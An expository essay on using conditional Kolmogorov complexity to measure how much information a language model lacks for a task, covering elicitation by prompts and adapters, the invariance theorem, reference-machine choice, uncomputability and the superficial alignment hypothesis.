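# Conditional Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of AI capability, and its dependence on a reference learner

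## Counting the information supplied to a model

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output when the program can also read some other data. Some AI researchers now use it, or quantities close to it, to measure what a trained model can do. In this case, the program can read the model, and the output must succeed at a task. The program's length is then the amount of information that must be added to the model to achieve that success. If very little is needed, the model probably had the ability already.

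Such a measure is needed because of how people build and use language models. In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training is any later work the developer does on the network to make it useful, such as training it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with further data for a narrower purpose. Prompting gives the model text, such as an instruction or a few worked examples, without changing its weights.

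A pre-trained model may fail a test, then pass it after a person or an automated procedure prompts or fine-tunes it. We call that person or procedure the elicitor, and whatever the elicitor supplies the extra input. How much of the pass is due to the model, and how much to the extra input?

A model sometimes seems to have nearly all the information a task requires before it is trained on that task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They froze all the weights and trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the network, consisting of 13 numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Thirteen numbers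 at two bytes each come to 208 bits. A two-digit answer takes six or seven bits to write down, so the adapter has room for about thirty answers and can't be storing the answers to the 7,500 training problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer solutions. The 15-point gain calls for some caution, because another comparison in the same paper uses other researchers' baseline of 88.2% for the model without the adapter, and the 13 numbers raise accuracy only to 91.8%.

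At the opposite extreme, a prompt lists every question on the test with its answer. Any model that can look things up in a list will pass, so passing is evidence of little beyond that ability.

A suitable prompt nearly always exists, so it doesn't help to ask only whether there is one. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single Transformer (the network design behind most language models) of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved something similar about models that people use. They wrote out a universal computer as 1,857 rules for rewriting symbols, which can run any program when applied repeatedly to a growing string. An automated search then found a prompt under which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct carried out every rule correctly.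 They repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. For these they trained a codebook, a pair of networks that translate the symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks also carried out every rule correctly.

If "capable" means that some extra input brings out the behaviour, a random network is capable of everything. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability, meaning that it makes a working prompt easier to find, but adds no computing power. That seems right, but it would also help to know how big the codebook is. It was trained on all 1,857 rules, so much of the information about them may be in the codebook rather than in the random network.

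*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if it can be made to perform the task by prompting, or by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used. The technique must be one that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This is the right condition, but the paper gives no way to check it and doesn't specify how much less data the fine-tuning must use. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), fine-tuning sometimes elicits an ability and sometimes teaches a new one, and standard metrics such as accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate the two cases.

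### The shortest input that suffices

One remedy is to measure the extra input by the length of the shortest input that suffices. Raw length is unsuitable because anyone can pad a prompt, and a clumsy elicitor would make a good model look bad. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a theory of shortest descriptions in the 1960s.

Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

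$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

A million zeros have a low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because hardly any program does better than quoting them in full. The conditional form gives the program a second string $y$ to read:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p, y) = x \,\}.$$

As Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out, having $y$ can never cost more than a constant number of bits, since a program is free to ignore it. How much $y$ saves depends on what it has to do with $x$. If $x$ is a novel and $y$ is the same novel with the chapters in reverse order, a few instructions are enough. If $y$ is a phone book, the program has to contain more or less the whole novel. (Bédard writes $C$ for this simple version and keeps $K$ for a variant in which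 no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where a program ends. The difference grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.)

Let $y$ be the model's weights and $x$ a program that solves the task to a set standard. The length of the shortest such program, given the weights, measures how much information the model lacked. The program can be a prompt, an adapter, or fine-tuning data with the code that trains on it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this measure for tasks and weights.

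The true minimum depends on the choice of $U$, and no general procedure can compute it, so researchers work with upper bounds, which are lengths known to be enough. The 208 bits are such a bound if the code that spreads the 13 numbers across the network counts as part of the machine. How close a bound is to the minimum depends on the search that produced it. When Morris and colleagues switched to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the model reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and matching the results of reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. The larger figure reflects a less effective search, since the model and the task were the same.

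A compressed adapter has to be judged by the behaviour it produces, because a more accurate copy of the adapter's numbers can keep much less of the improvement from fine-tuning. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) treat the adapter as a message to a receiver who already holds the frozen model, and look for the smallest file that keeps 90% of the improvement. At around one bit per number, one compression scheme reproduced an adapter with a relative error of 0.54 and kept 3% of the improvement, while another had an error of 0.56 and kept 86%. They also measured the same three datasets on seven frozen models. The file sizes differed substantially from model to model, and even the ranking of the datasets by size changed. The number of bits a dataset supplies therefore depends on the model, which is why the model has to appear in the formula as $y$.

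### A test made of coin flips

Suppose someone writes the answer key for a 1,000-question test by flipping a coin for each answer, with heads for "yes" and tails for "no", and sets the pass mark at 95%. How long must the extra input be for a model to pass?

A perfect score takes 1,000 bits, one for each question. A score of 95% is cheaper, because it leaves room for 50 mistakes and the elicitor doesn't care where they fall. The size of the discount comes from the binary entropy

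$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is the average information, in bits, in learning whether an event of probability $q$ happened. For $q = 0.05$ it is about 0.286, so the price of a pass is $1000 \times (1 - 0.286)$, or about 714 bits. A score of 90% costs 531 bits and 75% costs 189. A score of 50% costs nothing, since guessing does as well.

The formula comes from counting. A completed answer sheet passes on every key that differs from it in at most 50 places, and there are at most about $2^{286}$ such keys. A collection with a passing sheet for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible keys must therefore contain at least about $2^{714}$ sheets, and picking one sheet out of $2^{714}$ takes 714 bits.

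Suppose an elicitor supplies a 50-bit prompt and the model passes. Fewer than $2^{51}$ programs are at most 50 bits long. Each gives at most one answer sheet, so together they pass on fewer than $2^{338}$ of the $2^{1000}$ keys. If the key comes from fair coin flips, the probability that any of these programs passes is below $2^{-662}$, which is too small for luck to explain the pass. Trying every short program and keeping the best would not help, because the bound already covers all of them. About 664 of the 714 bits therefore came from somewhere other than the prompt.

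Bédard proves the version of this argument that allows no mistakes. Fewer than one in $2^c$ strings of a given length has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. The result also holds when the programs may read a second string $y$. This is the important part for AI models, because $y$ can be a model's weights, and fifteen gigabytes of weights do not help a program reproduce the results of coin flips made later.

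The counting works only if both the computer and the model were fixed before anyone knew the answers. Someone who has seen the answer key can design a computer on which the one-bit program "1" prints all thousand answers, so a short program on that machine is evidence only of how the computer was designed. They can also train the model on the key. A 50-bit prompt may then be enough to produce the answers, because the model has memorised them as a pupil might memorise last year's exam.

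The count therefore measures how much information did not come from the prompt. It doesn't determine whether that information came from the model's training or was built into the computer. The answers may also be predictable from some rule, as they are in most tests worth setting. In GSM8K, they follow from the questions by arithmetic, so a program that can do the arithmetic doesn't need a list of the answers.

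### Pricing data with a predictor

Nobody can search through all programs, so many practical measures get their bits from probabilities. Imagine a sender and a receiver who share a predictor, meaning anything that assigns a probability to each possible next item. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the item that actually came, the code length of that item is

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}.$$

An item with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, an item with probability 1/8 takes three, and a nearly certain item takes almost none. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Identifying the winner by number takes three bits per race. If the first four horses instead get codewords of one, two, three and four bits, and the other four get six bits each, the average falls to two bits. The codewords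 cannot all be short, because when no codeword may be the beginning of another, their lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$ must satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_n 2^{-l_n} \le 1$. Each short codeword takes up a large share of this sum, and the average length is lowest when the terms $2^{-l_n}$ are proportional to the probabilities.

A codeword has a whole number of bits, but $-\log_2 p$ usually isn't a whole number. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding an entire sequence as one number. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose widths are the probabilities of the possible first items, and keeps the piece for the actual first item. The sender then divides that piece in the same proportions as the probabilities of the possible second items, and so on. The width of the last piece is the product of the actual items' probabilities, and a binary fraction that identifies the piece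 needs at most two bits more than the sum of the items' $-\log_2 p$ values. The receiver uses the same predictor to make the same divisions and recover the items.

We can measure the information in a prompt or dataset by the number of bits needed to encode it using a predictor, but this number depends on the predictor as much as on the text. An English instruction takes few bits to encode with a predictor trained on English, and many more with one trained only on Finnish.

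The predictor can also learn during transmission. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called prequential coding, step by step. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same three photographs of birds, and the sender has to convey the species of each, out of eight. They start with identical copies of an untrained learner, which gives every species a probability of 1/8, so the first label takes 3 bits. Both then train their copies on the first photograph and its label. If the learner now gives the correct second label a probability of 1/4, that label takes 2 bits. They train again on both labelled photographs, and if the correct third label gets a probability of 1/2, it takes 1 bit. The total is 6 bits, compared with 9 without learning. Finally, both train on all three labelled photographs, which gives the receiver the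 trained model without the sender having to transmit its weights.

Write $\theta_i$ for the learner's state after $i$ items. The prequential code length of a dataset $D$ with items $d_1, \dots, d_N$ is then

$$L(D) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(d_{i+1}).$$

$L$ is the area under the curve that plots the number of bits needed to encode each item against the number of items before it, and it is small for a fast learner.

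Suppose the model in the same example has already been pre-trained on books about birds. If it gives each correct label a probability of 1/2 from the start, the three labels take 3 bits instead of 6. The labels are the same, so the reduction comes from the model's earlier training. Elmoznino and colleagues note that $L$ leaves out the learner, and that a proper upper bound on $K(D)$ must also include the length of the learner's description. For a simple learning algorithm, this may be a few kilobytes of code. For a pre-trained model, it could be the whole file of weights, which is fifteen gigabytes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 3-bit reduction would be negligible by comparison. To get a useful number, we have to treat the model as given, which puts it back in the place of $y$.

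## The choice of reference machine and the limits of computation

When $y$ is the model, the only free choice left in $K(x \mid y)$ is the computer $U$ that runs the program. Different computers run programs in different languages, so the shortest program for the same output usually has a different length on each. The invariance theorem, a result from the 1960s, limits how much those lengths can differ.

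### How far two machines can disagree

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. The theorem states that there is a constant $c$, which depends on $U$ and $V$ but not on the strings, such that

$$|K_U(x \mid y) - K_V(x \mid y)| \le c \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

To prove it, take the shortest program $q$ that makes $V$ print $x$ when it can read $y$. Now write an interpreter for $V$ in the language of $U$. This is a program $h$ that treats whatever follows it as a program for $V$, carries it out step by step and lets it read $y$. On $U$, the combined program $hq$ prints $x$, so

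$$K_U(x \mid y) \le K_V(x \mid y) + |h|.$$

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with $U$ and $V$ exchanged, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on $x$ or $y$, so $c$ is the same whether $y$ is empty or fifteen gigabytes of weights. Bédard gives LISP and Python as an example. For any string, the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, because an interpreter for each language can be written in the other.

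The input must also mark where $h$ ends and $q$ begins. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, describe a simple method that puts a 0 before every bit of $h$, then a 1 where the next 0 would go to mark the end. For an interpreter of 100,000 bits, this adds 100,001 bits. Writing only the length of $h$ in this padded form, followed by $h$ itself unchanged, adds just 35 bits. They also point out that a fair comparison requires measuring lengths in bits, since a larger alphabet makes every program look shorter. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token counts as 17 bits and a ten-token prompt as 170.

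The theorem needs machines that accept another machine's programs unchanged after a header. Some machines can run any program and still fail this condition. Bédard's example is a machine that takes the program $q$ as a row of ones, where the number of ones is the number $q$ represents. A program of 100 bits then becomes a row of more than $10^{30}$ ones, and no constant bounds the increase in length.

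### A machine with the answer built in

The constant doesn't depend on the string, but it can be of any size. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows this with a string $s$ of a million coin flips and an ordinary universal computer, $U_{\text{nice}}$. On $U_{\text{nice}}$ the shortest program for $s$ almost certainly has about a million bits. He then defines a second computer:

$$U_{\text{bad}}(p) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } p = 0, \\ U_{\text{nice}}(q) & \text{if } p = 1q. \end{cases}$$

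$U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal because, when its input starts with a 1, it runs the rest on $U_{\text{nice}}$. A string's shortest program is therefore at most one bit longer on $U_{\text{bad}}$ than on $U_{\text{nice}}$, and the shortest program for $s$ on $U_{\text{bad}}$ is one bit long. The invariance theorem holds for this pair of machines with a constant of about a million.

The same construction works for any single string $s$, giving a universal machine that prints $s$ from a one-bit program. The computer built around an answer key is one example. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) note in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that the construction can also reverse the order of two strings, because building the more complex one into the machine makes it the simpler of the two.

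Let $s$ be a program that solves school maths problems with 90% accuracy. On a reference machine with $s$ built in, $K(s \mid y)$ is one bit for every $y$, so by this measure every model can do school maths, and so can a file of random numbers.

The usual defence is that the constant becomes negligible for long strings. A 50,000-bit interpreter, for example, is negligible next to a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But the invariance theorem doesn't specify how long a string must be. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local*, stress that the size of the constant is generally unknown, and that the theorem gives no information about how the values on two machines behave for shorter strings. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, call the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

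I think the defence is especially weak for capability, because we want to measure what the model lacks, and a capable model lacks little. The adapter that Morris and colleagues trained has 208 bits. A larger $y$ doesn't help either. As the model improves, the program that completes it gets shorter, so the constant becomes larger by comparison.

### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would arrive at $U_{\text{bad}}$ by accident, so one could rule out such machines and hope that the rest roughly agree. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick one machine without being arbitrary, but he supposed that estimates from "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically unique.

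He offered this as an expectation, without proving it or defining "reasonable". A disagreement of a few hundred bits matters little for *War and Peace*, which takes millions of bits even when compressed, but for a 208-bit adapter it would be larger than the whole measurement.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) tries to define "reasonable". It calls a machine natural if it doesn't make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple, and proposes testing this by whether the machine has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. $U_{\text{bad}}$ fails this test because an interpreter for it on $U_{\text{nice}}$ has to contain all million bits of $s$. Similarly, someone can design a programming language in which "print j" produces a long random string, but translating the program into the processor's own instructions requires including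 the whole string.

The test has two gaps. First, someone has to choose the agreed machine. The obvious choice is the most natural one, but Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this criterion is circular. Second, someone has to decide how short an interpreter must be to pass. A million hidden bits would stand out in any interpreter, but the 1,000-bit answer key to a test would not stand out in an interpreter of 50,000 bits. The test therefore detects large cheats but misses those of about the size that matters for a prompt or a small adapter.

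Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest making the choice of machine matter less by supplying a great deal of background knowledge $y$. The machine can read $y$ as a second input, as in $K(x \mid y)$, or $y$ can go in front of $x$ as if it were earlier data. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory, but the results differ on $U_{\text{bad}}$. With $y$ as a second input, $s$ still takes only one bit, so conditional complexity keeps the machine's bias toward $s$. With $y$ in front, the machine has to print $y$ followed by $s$. Its built-in program prints only $s$, so it has to fall back on $U_{\text{nice}}$, and adding $s$ takes about a million bits again.

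Müller tried to avoid choosing a single machine by averaging over all of them, giving little weight to the unnatural ones. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. Once a machine has read the first few bits of its input, its behavior on the rest defines a new machine, so every bit turns one machine into another. Reading a 1 turns $U_{\text{bad}}$ into $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ has to read about a million bits before it behaves like $U_{\text{bad}}$. Müller therefore studied a random walk over the universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to another universal machine, in which case it reads that one. If the walk had settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would have been natural weights for the machines.

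It doesn't settle. Müller constructed universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ such that $M_i$ turns into $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$ after reading $i$ bits. The probability that a walk starting at $M_1$ follows this path forever is at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} (1 - 2^{-i}) \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that can wander off for good in this way has no stable frequencies.

Some smaller collections of machines do have them, but no such collection is uniquely natural. Applying the same reversible relabelling to the outputs of every machine in a collection that works produces another that works equally well, with the probabilities moved to the new labels. Müller compares this with describing the particles in a box of gas, where one may list either the positions or the velocities first. He concludes that this freedom to rename things will defeat every attempt to remove the constants.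 Rathmanner and Hutter make the related point that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding for the machines it simulates.

Müller argues convincingly that no machine is uniquely correct, but the argument is weaker against Kolmogorov's hope that reasonable machines give similar complexities. A relabelling with a short program, such as one that lists velocities before positions, changes complexities only by about the length of that program. A relabelling that gives a million coin flips a low complexity has to contain the flips itself, so its program is long. But whether a program counts as short also depends on the machine.

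Other researchers have looked for agreement by experiment. Their method uses algorithmic probability, $m(x)$, which is the probability that a program made of random bits prints $x$. Simple strings come up often, and the coding theorem makes this exact up to a constant:

$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1).$$

One can therefore estimate complexities by running many very small machines and counting how often each output appears. Delahaye and Zenil used all 4,096 Turing machines (simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape) with two states and two symbols. Among three-bit outputs, 000 had a frequency of 0.436 and 001 a frequency of 0.003, which correspond to complexities of about 1.2 and 8.4 bits. They compared these frequencies with those from the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. After they grouped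 strings that differ only by reversal or by exchanging 0 and 1, the order of the groups by frequency was the same for both kinds of machine.

This is weak evidence, because there are only three such groups among the three-bit strings, and two unrelated rankings of three groups agree one time in six. The format for writing down the small machines is also a choice. Zenil and colleagues extend the method to longer strings by cutting them into blocks and looking for a small program for each block. They find that when the method loses accuracy, it behaves like Shannon entropy, a statistical measure. A program that adapts a language model is far longer than any string on which these experiments have shown that machines agree.

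In practice, researchers pick a familiar machine and say which one it is, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do with a Python interpreter.

### Why no program can compute the minimum

Even if everyone agrees on $U$, there is no general procedure for finding $K(x \mid y)$. Trying all programs in order of length until one prints $x$ does not work, because some programs run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always distinguish a program that will never stop from one that needs more time.

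The impossibility also follows from a paradox about descriptions, which Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that, by definition, has no description that short.

Replacing descriptions with programs turns the paradox into a proof. Suppose that, for a fixed $y$, some program $M$ computes $K(x \mid y)$ for every $x$. We can then build a larger program that goes through all strings in order, uses $M$ to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first string whose complexity is greater than $n$. Such a string exists because only finitely many strings have programs of $n$ bits or fewer. The larger program consists of $M$, some code of fixed length and the number $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits to encode so that the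 machine can recognise where it ends.

Say that $M$ and the fixed code take 10,000 bits, and let $n$ be 20,000. The whole program then has about 10,030 bits, and it prints a string that supposedly has no program of 20,000 bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so $M$ cannot exist. If $M$ were longer, a larger $n$ would give the same contradiction, because $n$ grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it down.

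Any program that works still gives an upper bound, and a systematic search eventually reaches the minimum. In round $i$, the search runs every program of at most $i$ bits for $i$ steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. Programs that never stop can't block the search, because each runs for only $i$ steps per round. The recorded length never increases, and at some point it equals $K(x \mid y)$. But nobody can tell when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running.

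This search is infeasible for language models because there are about $4 \times 10^{62}$ strings of 208 bits. Researchers use training and automated prompt search instead, and a bound found this way is just as valid. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the procedure that found it. This is correct for an upper bound because anyone who has the program can run it without repeating the search.

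### What mathematics can prove about a single string

The proof above rules out a general method, but it leaves open whether someone could prove a lower bound for one particular string. Gregory Chaitin showed that this is also impossible for bounds above a certain size.

Chaitin's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference whose theorems a program can list. For every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a constant $k$ such that the system cannot prove "$K(x) > k$" for any string $x$, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. According to Bédard, $k$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems.

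The proof is Berry's paradox again. A program can list the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "$K(x) > k$", and then print that $x$. The program contains code to list the theorems, the number $k$ and a little fixed code, and we can choose $k$ to be larger than its total length in bits. If the system proved such a theorem, the program would print $x$ using fewer than $k$ bits, and the theorem would be false. The argument still holds if the program can read $y$, so the same limit applies to $K(x \mid y)$ however large the model is.

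The limit on provable complexity is low, because a few kilobytes of code should be enough to list the theorems of standard set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics. So nobody can prove from the axioms of set theory that any particular string, including the weights of any language model, has a complexity of more than some tens of thousands of bits.

The 714-bit bound for the test made of coin flips doesn't contradict this. The bound holds with overwhelming probability over the random choice of key, but that doesn't prove it for any particular key. The argument also requires the key to be random, so it gives no lower bound for most abilities that people want to measure, such as arithmetic or French grammar, whose rules weren't drawn at random.

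### Showing presence and showing absence

If a short input enables the model to do a task, the model lacked little of what the task requires, provided that the reference machine was fixed beforehand and the test questions are new. Anyone can check this by running the input file and measuring its length. That length remains an upper bound on what the model lacked, even if later research finds a shorter file.

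A failed search shows only that one procedure, with one budget, found nothing, so the ability may still be present. If Morris and colleagues had tried only supervised fine-tuning, they might have concluded that the model needed a much larger adapter than 13 numbers.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) provide an even clearer case in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, because they knew in advance that a simple solution existed. They constructed by hand a simple set of weights with which a Transformer solves an algorithmic task and generalises well. They also designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions and favours this solution. Standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find it. A researcher who had seen only the training runs would have had no sign that a simple solution existed.

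The asymmetry matters most to a developer who wants to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because that claim needs a lower bound on the extra input and searches give only upper bounds. It also affects comparisons between models. If the shortest known input is 1,000 bits for one model and 5,000 for another, the second model may still have an undiscovered input of 500 bits. Any measure that subtracts one complexity from another has a worse problem, since the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

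If a search procedure reliably finds short inputs where they are known to exist, its failure to find one is some evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the new case resembles the known ones, which is hard to judge for an ability that nobody has yet seen in the model.

Exhaustive search can establish lower bounds for very short inputs of a restricted kind, such as prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible one-token prompts, and a laboratory can try them all. But there are ten billion two-token prompts and $10^{15}$ three-token prompts, so the search soon becomes impractical. It also doesn't cover adapters or programs. Within its range, it can show that no prompt works, because every trial ends once the model has written an answer of limited length.

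### Limits on time and memory

The same idea works for programs in general. If we allow only programs that finish within a set number of steps and use a set amount of memory, the shortest such program is computable, because we can run every candidate up to the limit and discard those that haven't finished. Shaw and colleagues explain that this limited complexity falls toward the unlimited value as the limits rise.

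A computable problem can still be infeasible to solve, as searching all $4 \times 10^{62}$ strings of 208 bits would be. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the difference between incomputable and infeasible problems matters little in practice, since both call for approximation.

For measuring capability, the greater benefit of a time limit is that it excludes very slow programs. With unlimited time, a short program can play perfect chess without a model by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the best move. The complexity of perfect chess is therefore a few thousand bits whatever $y$ is, and even an untrained network would count as an almost perfect chess player. If each move has to take less than a minute, the exhaustive program is too slow, and what a trained model has learned about chess begins to shorten the program required.

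A time limit breaks the invariance guarantee, because the proof relied on one machine imitating another step by step, which takes time. Suppose the limit is a million steps, and the shortest program on $V$ takes 900,000. If $U$ needs ten steps to imitate each step of $V$, the same program takes nine million steps on $U$ and exceeds the limit. The shortest program that finishes in time on $U$ may be much longer, and the length of the interpreter no longer bounds the difference. The inequality holds only if $U$ gets more time than $V$. Shaw and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for limits that grow without end, and they acknowledge that the constant still matters because real models and datasets are finite. Leonid Levin's variant replaces the fixed limit by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

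One can also give up universality. Romano and colleagues designed a small language for describing strings of zeros and ones, built from operations such as printing and repeating. Complexity in this language can be computed quickly, and they used it to study the patterns people leave when they try to produce random sequences. But a language that cannot interpret every other language has no invariance theorem. This one also cannot compute the binary digits of π, which have a short program in any universal language. Romano and colleagues left out the means to do so deliberately, because people don't notice that pattern either.

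## The shortest adaptation program given a model's weights

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a strong instruction-following assistant, LIMA. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means adapting a model to its users. Other researchers supported the hypothesis by adapting models with very small adapters, or with a good prompt and no change to the weights.

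Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn a thousand examples, a small adapter and a good prompt into computer programs that can read the model's weights, and compare the programs' lengths in bits. Before this, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and it wasn't obvious that all three were evidence for the same claim. The researchers had first spent months looking inside the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, but gave up because autoencoders trained on the same model found very different features.

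### Tasks, scores and complexity

A task $T$ has four parts: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that grades each pair of input and output. In school maths, "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" is an input and "five" is an output, and $S$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average grade on inputs drawn from $p$:

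$$\mathrm{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))].$$

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, |P| : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

This program has to contain everything it uses. For school maths at 90% it is presumably very long, since it has to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights $\theta$ as well:

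$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, |P| : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

Kolmogorov complexity is the special case in which the task has no input and accepts only one output string. The general form suits AI models better because it covers questions nobody has written down yet and allows mistakes. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it is uncomputable, and changing the reference machine changes it by at most a constant.

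The information that the model contains about the task is the difference between the two complexities:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

If the shortest program takes a billion bits without the model and 4,000 with it, the model contains almost a billion bits about the task. $I$ can't exceed the complexity of the weights by more than a constant, because a program without access to the model can include a compressed copy of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using $I$ to judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights, because if $I$ is low for a dangerous task, the weights don't make that task easier. But the researchers never calculate $I$, since estimating $C(T_\delta)$ would require finding the shortest program that works without a pre-trained model.

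The superficial alignment hypothesis can be stated using conditional complexity. A model with weights $\theta$ is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task $T$ if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits, given the weights, can reach performance $\delta$ on the task. The hypothesis is that a pre-trained model is adaptable, with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$, to many complex tasks of practical interest.

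Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose how small the program must be or how high it must score, so they set no threshold and measure the whole trade-off. They try many programs and keep each one that no other program matches or beats on both length and score. The remaining programs form a curve, from which a reader can look up the program length needed for whatever score seems high enough. Without a threshold, however, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a defender can always answer a score that needs a long program by pointing to a lower score.

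### Three ways to build a short program

The first kind of program contains training examples, compressed by prequential coding with the pre-trained model as the learner. It trains the model on these examples and then answers the test questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples, as well as the full datasets.

The dataset for school maths was MetaMath, an expanded version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples. Compressed using the model, the whole set takes about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, or roughly 76 bits per example. That is enough to store fewer than ten characters of uncompressed text, so the model could predict nearly all of each example.

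Another kind of program contains the weights of an adapter. The standard design is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while the thinnest pair, one column and one row, has 8,192. At 16 bits per weight, that pair takes about 131,000 bits, and an adapter usually modifies many matrices. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a variant, Bayesian-LoRA, that learns how thin each pair can be and how precisely to store its numbers.

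Finally, a program can contain a prompt compressed with the model's own predictions. The program decodes the prompt and puts it before each test question. Some prompts contained only worked examples, while others contained two examples and a handwritten explanation of the task.

Each program also includes a short Python script that loads the model and runs it. The total length is the size of the script plus the size of the data, adapter or prompt.

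### How much performance a few thousand bits buy

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Olmo3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

The script takes up most of those bytes. If the program prompts the model, the script takes 3,704 bits and leaves 654 for the compressed text. If it trains on a subset of the data, the script takes 2,832 bits and leaves 1,526. Running the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the adapted program is only 1,406 bits longer than the unadapted one. This difference seems to be a better estimate of the number of bits the extra input required.

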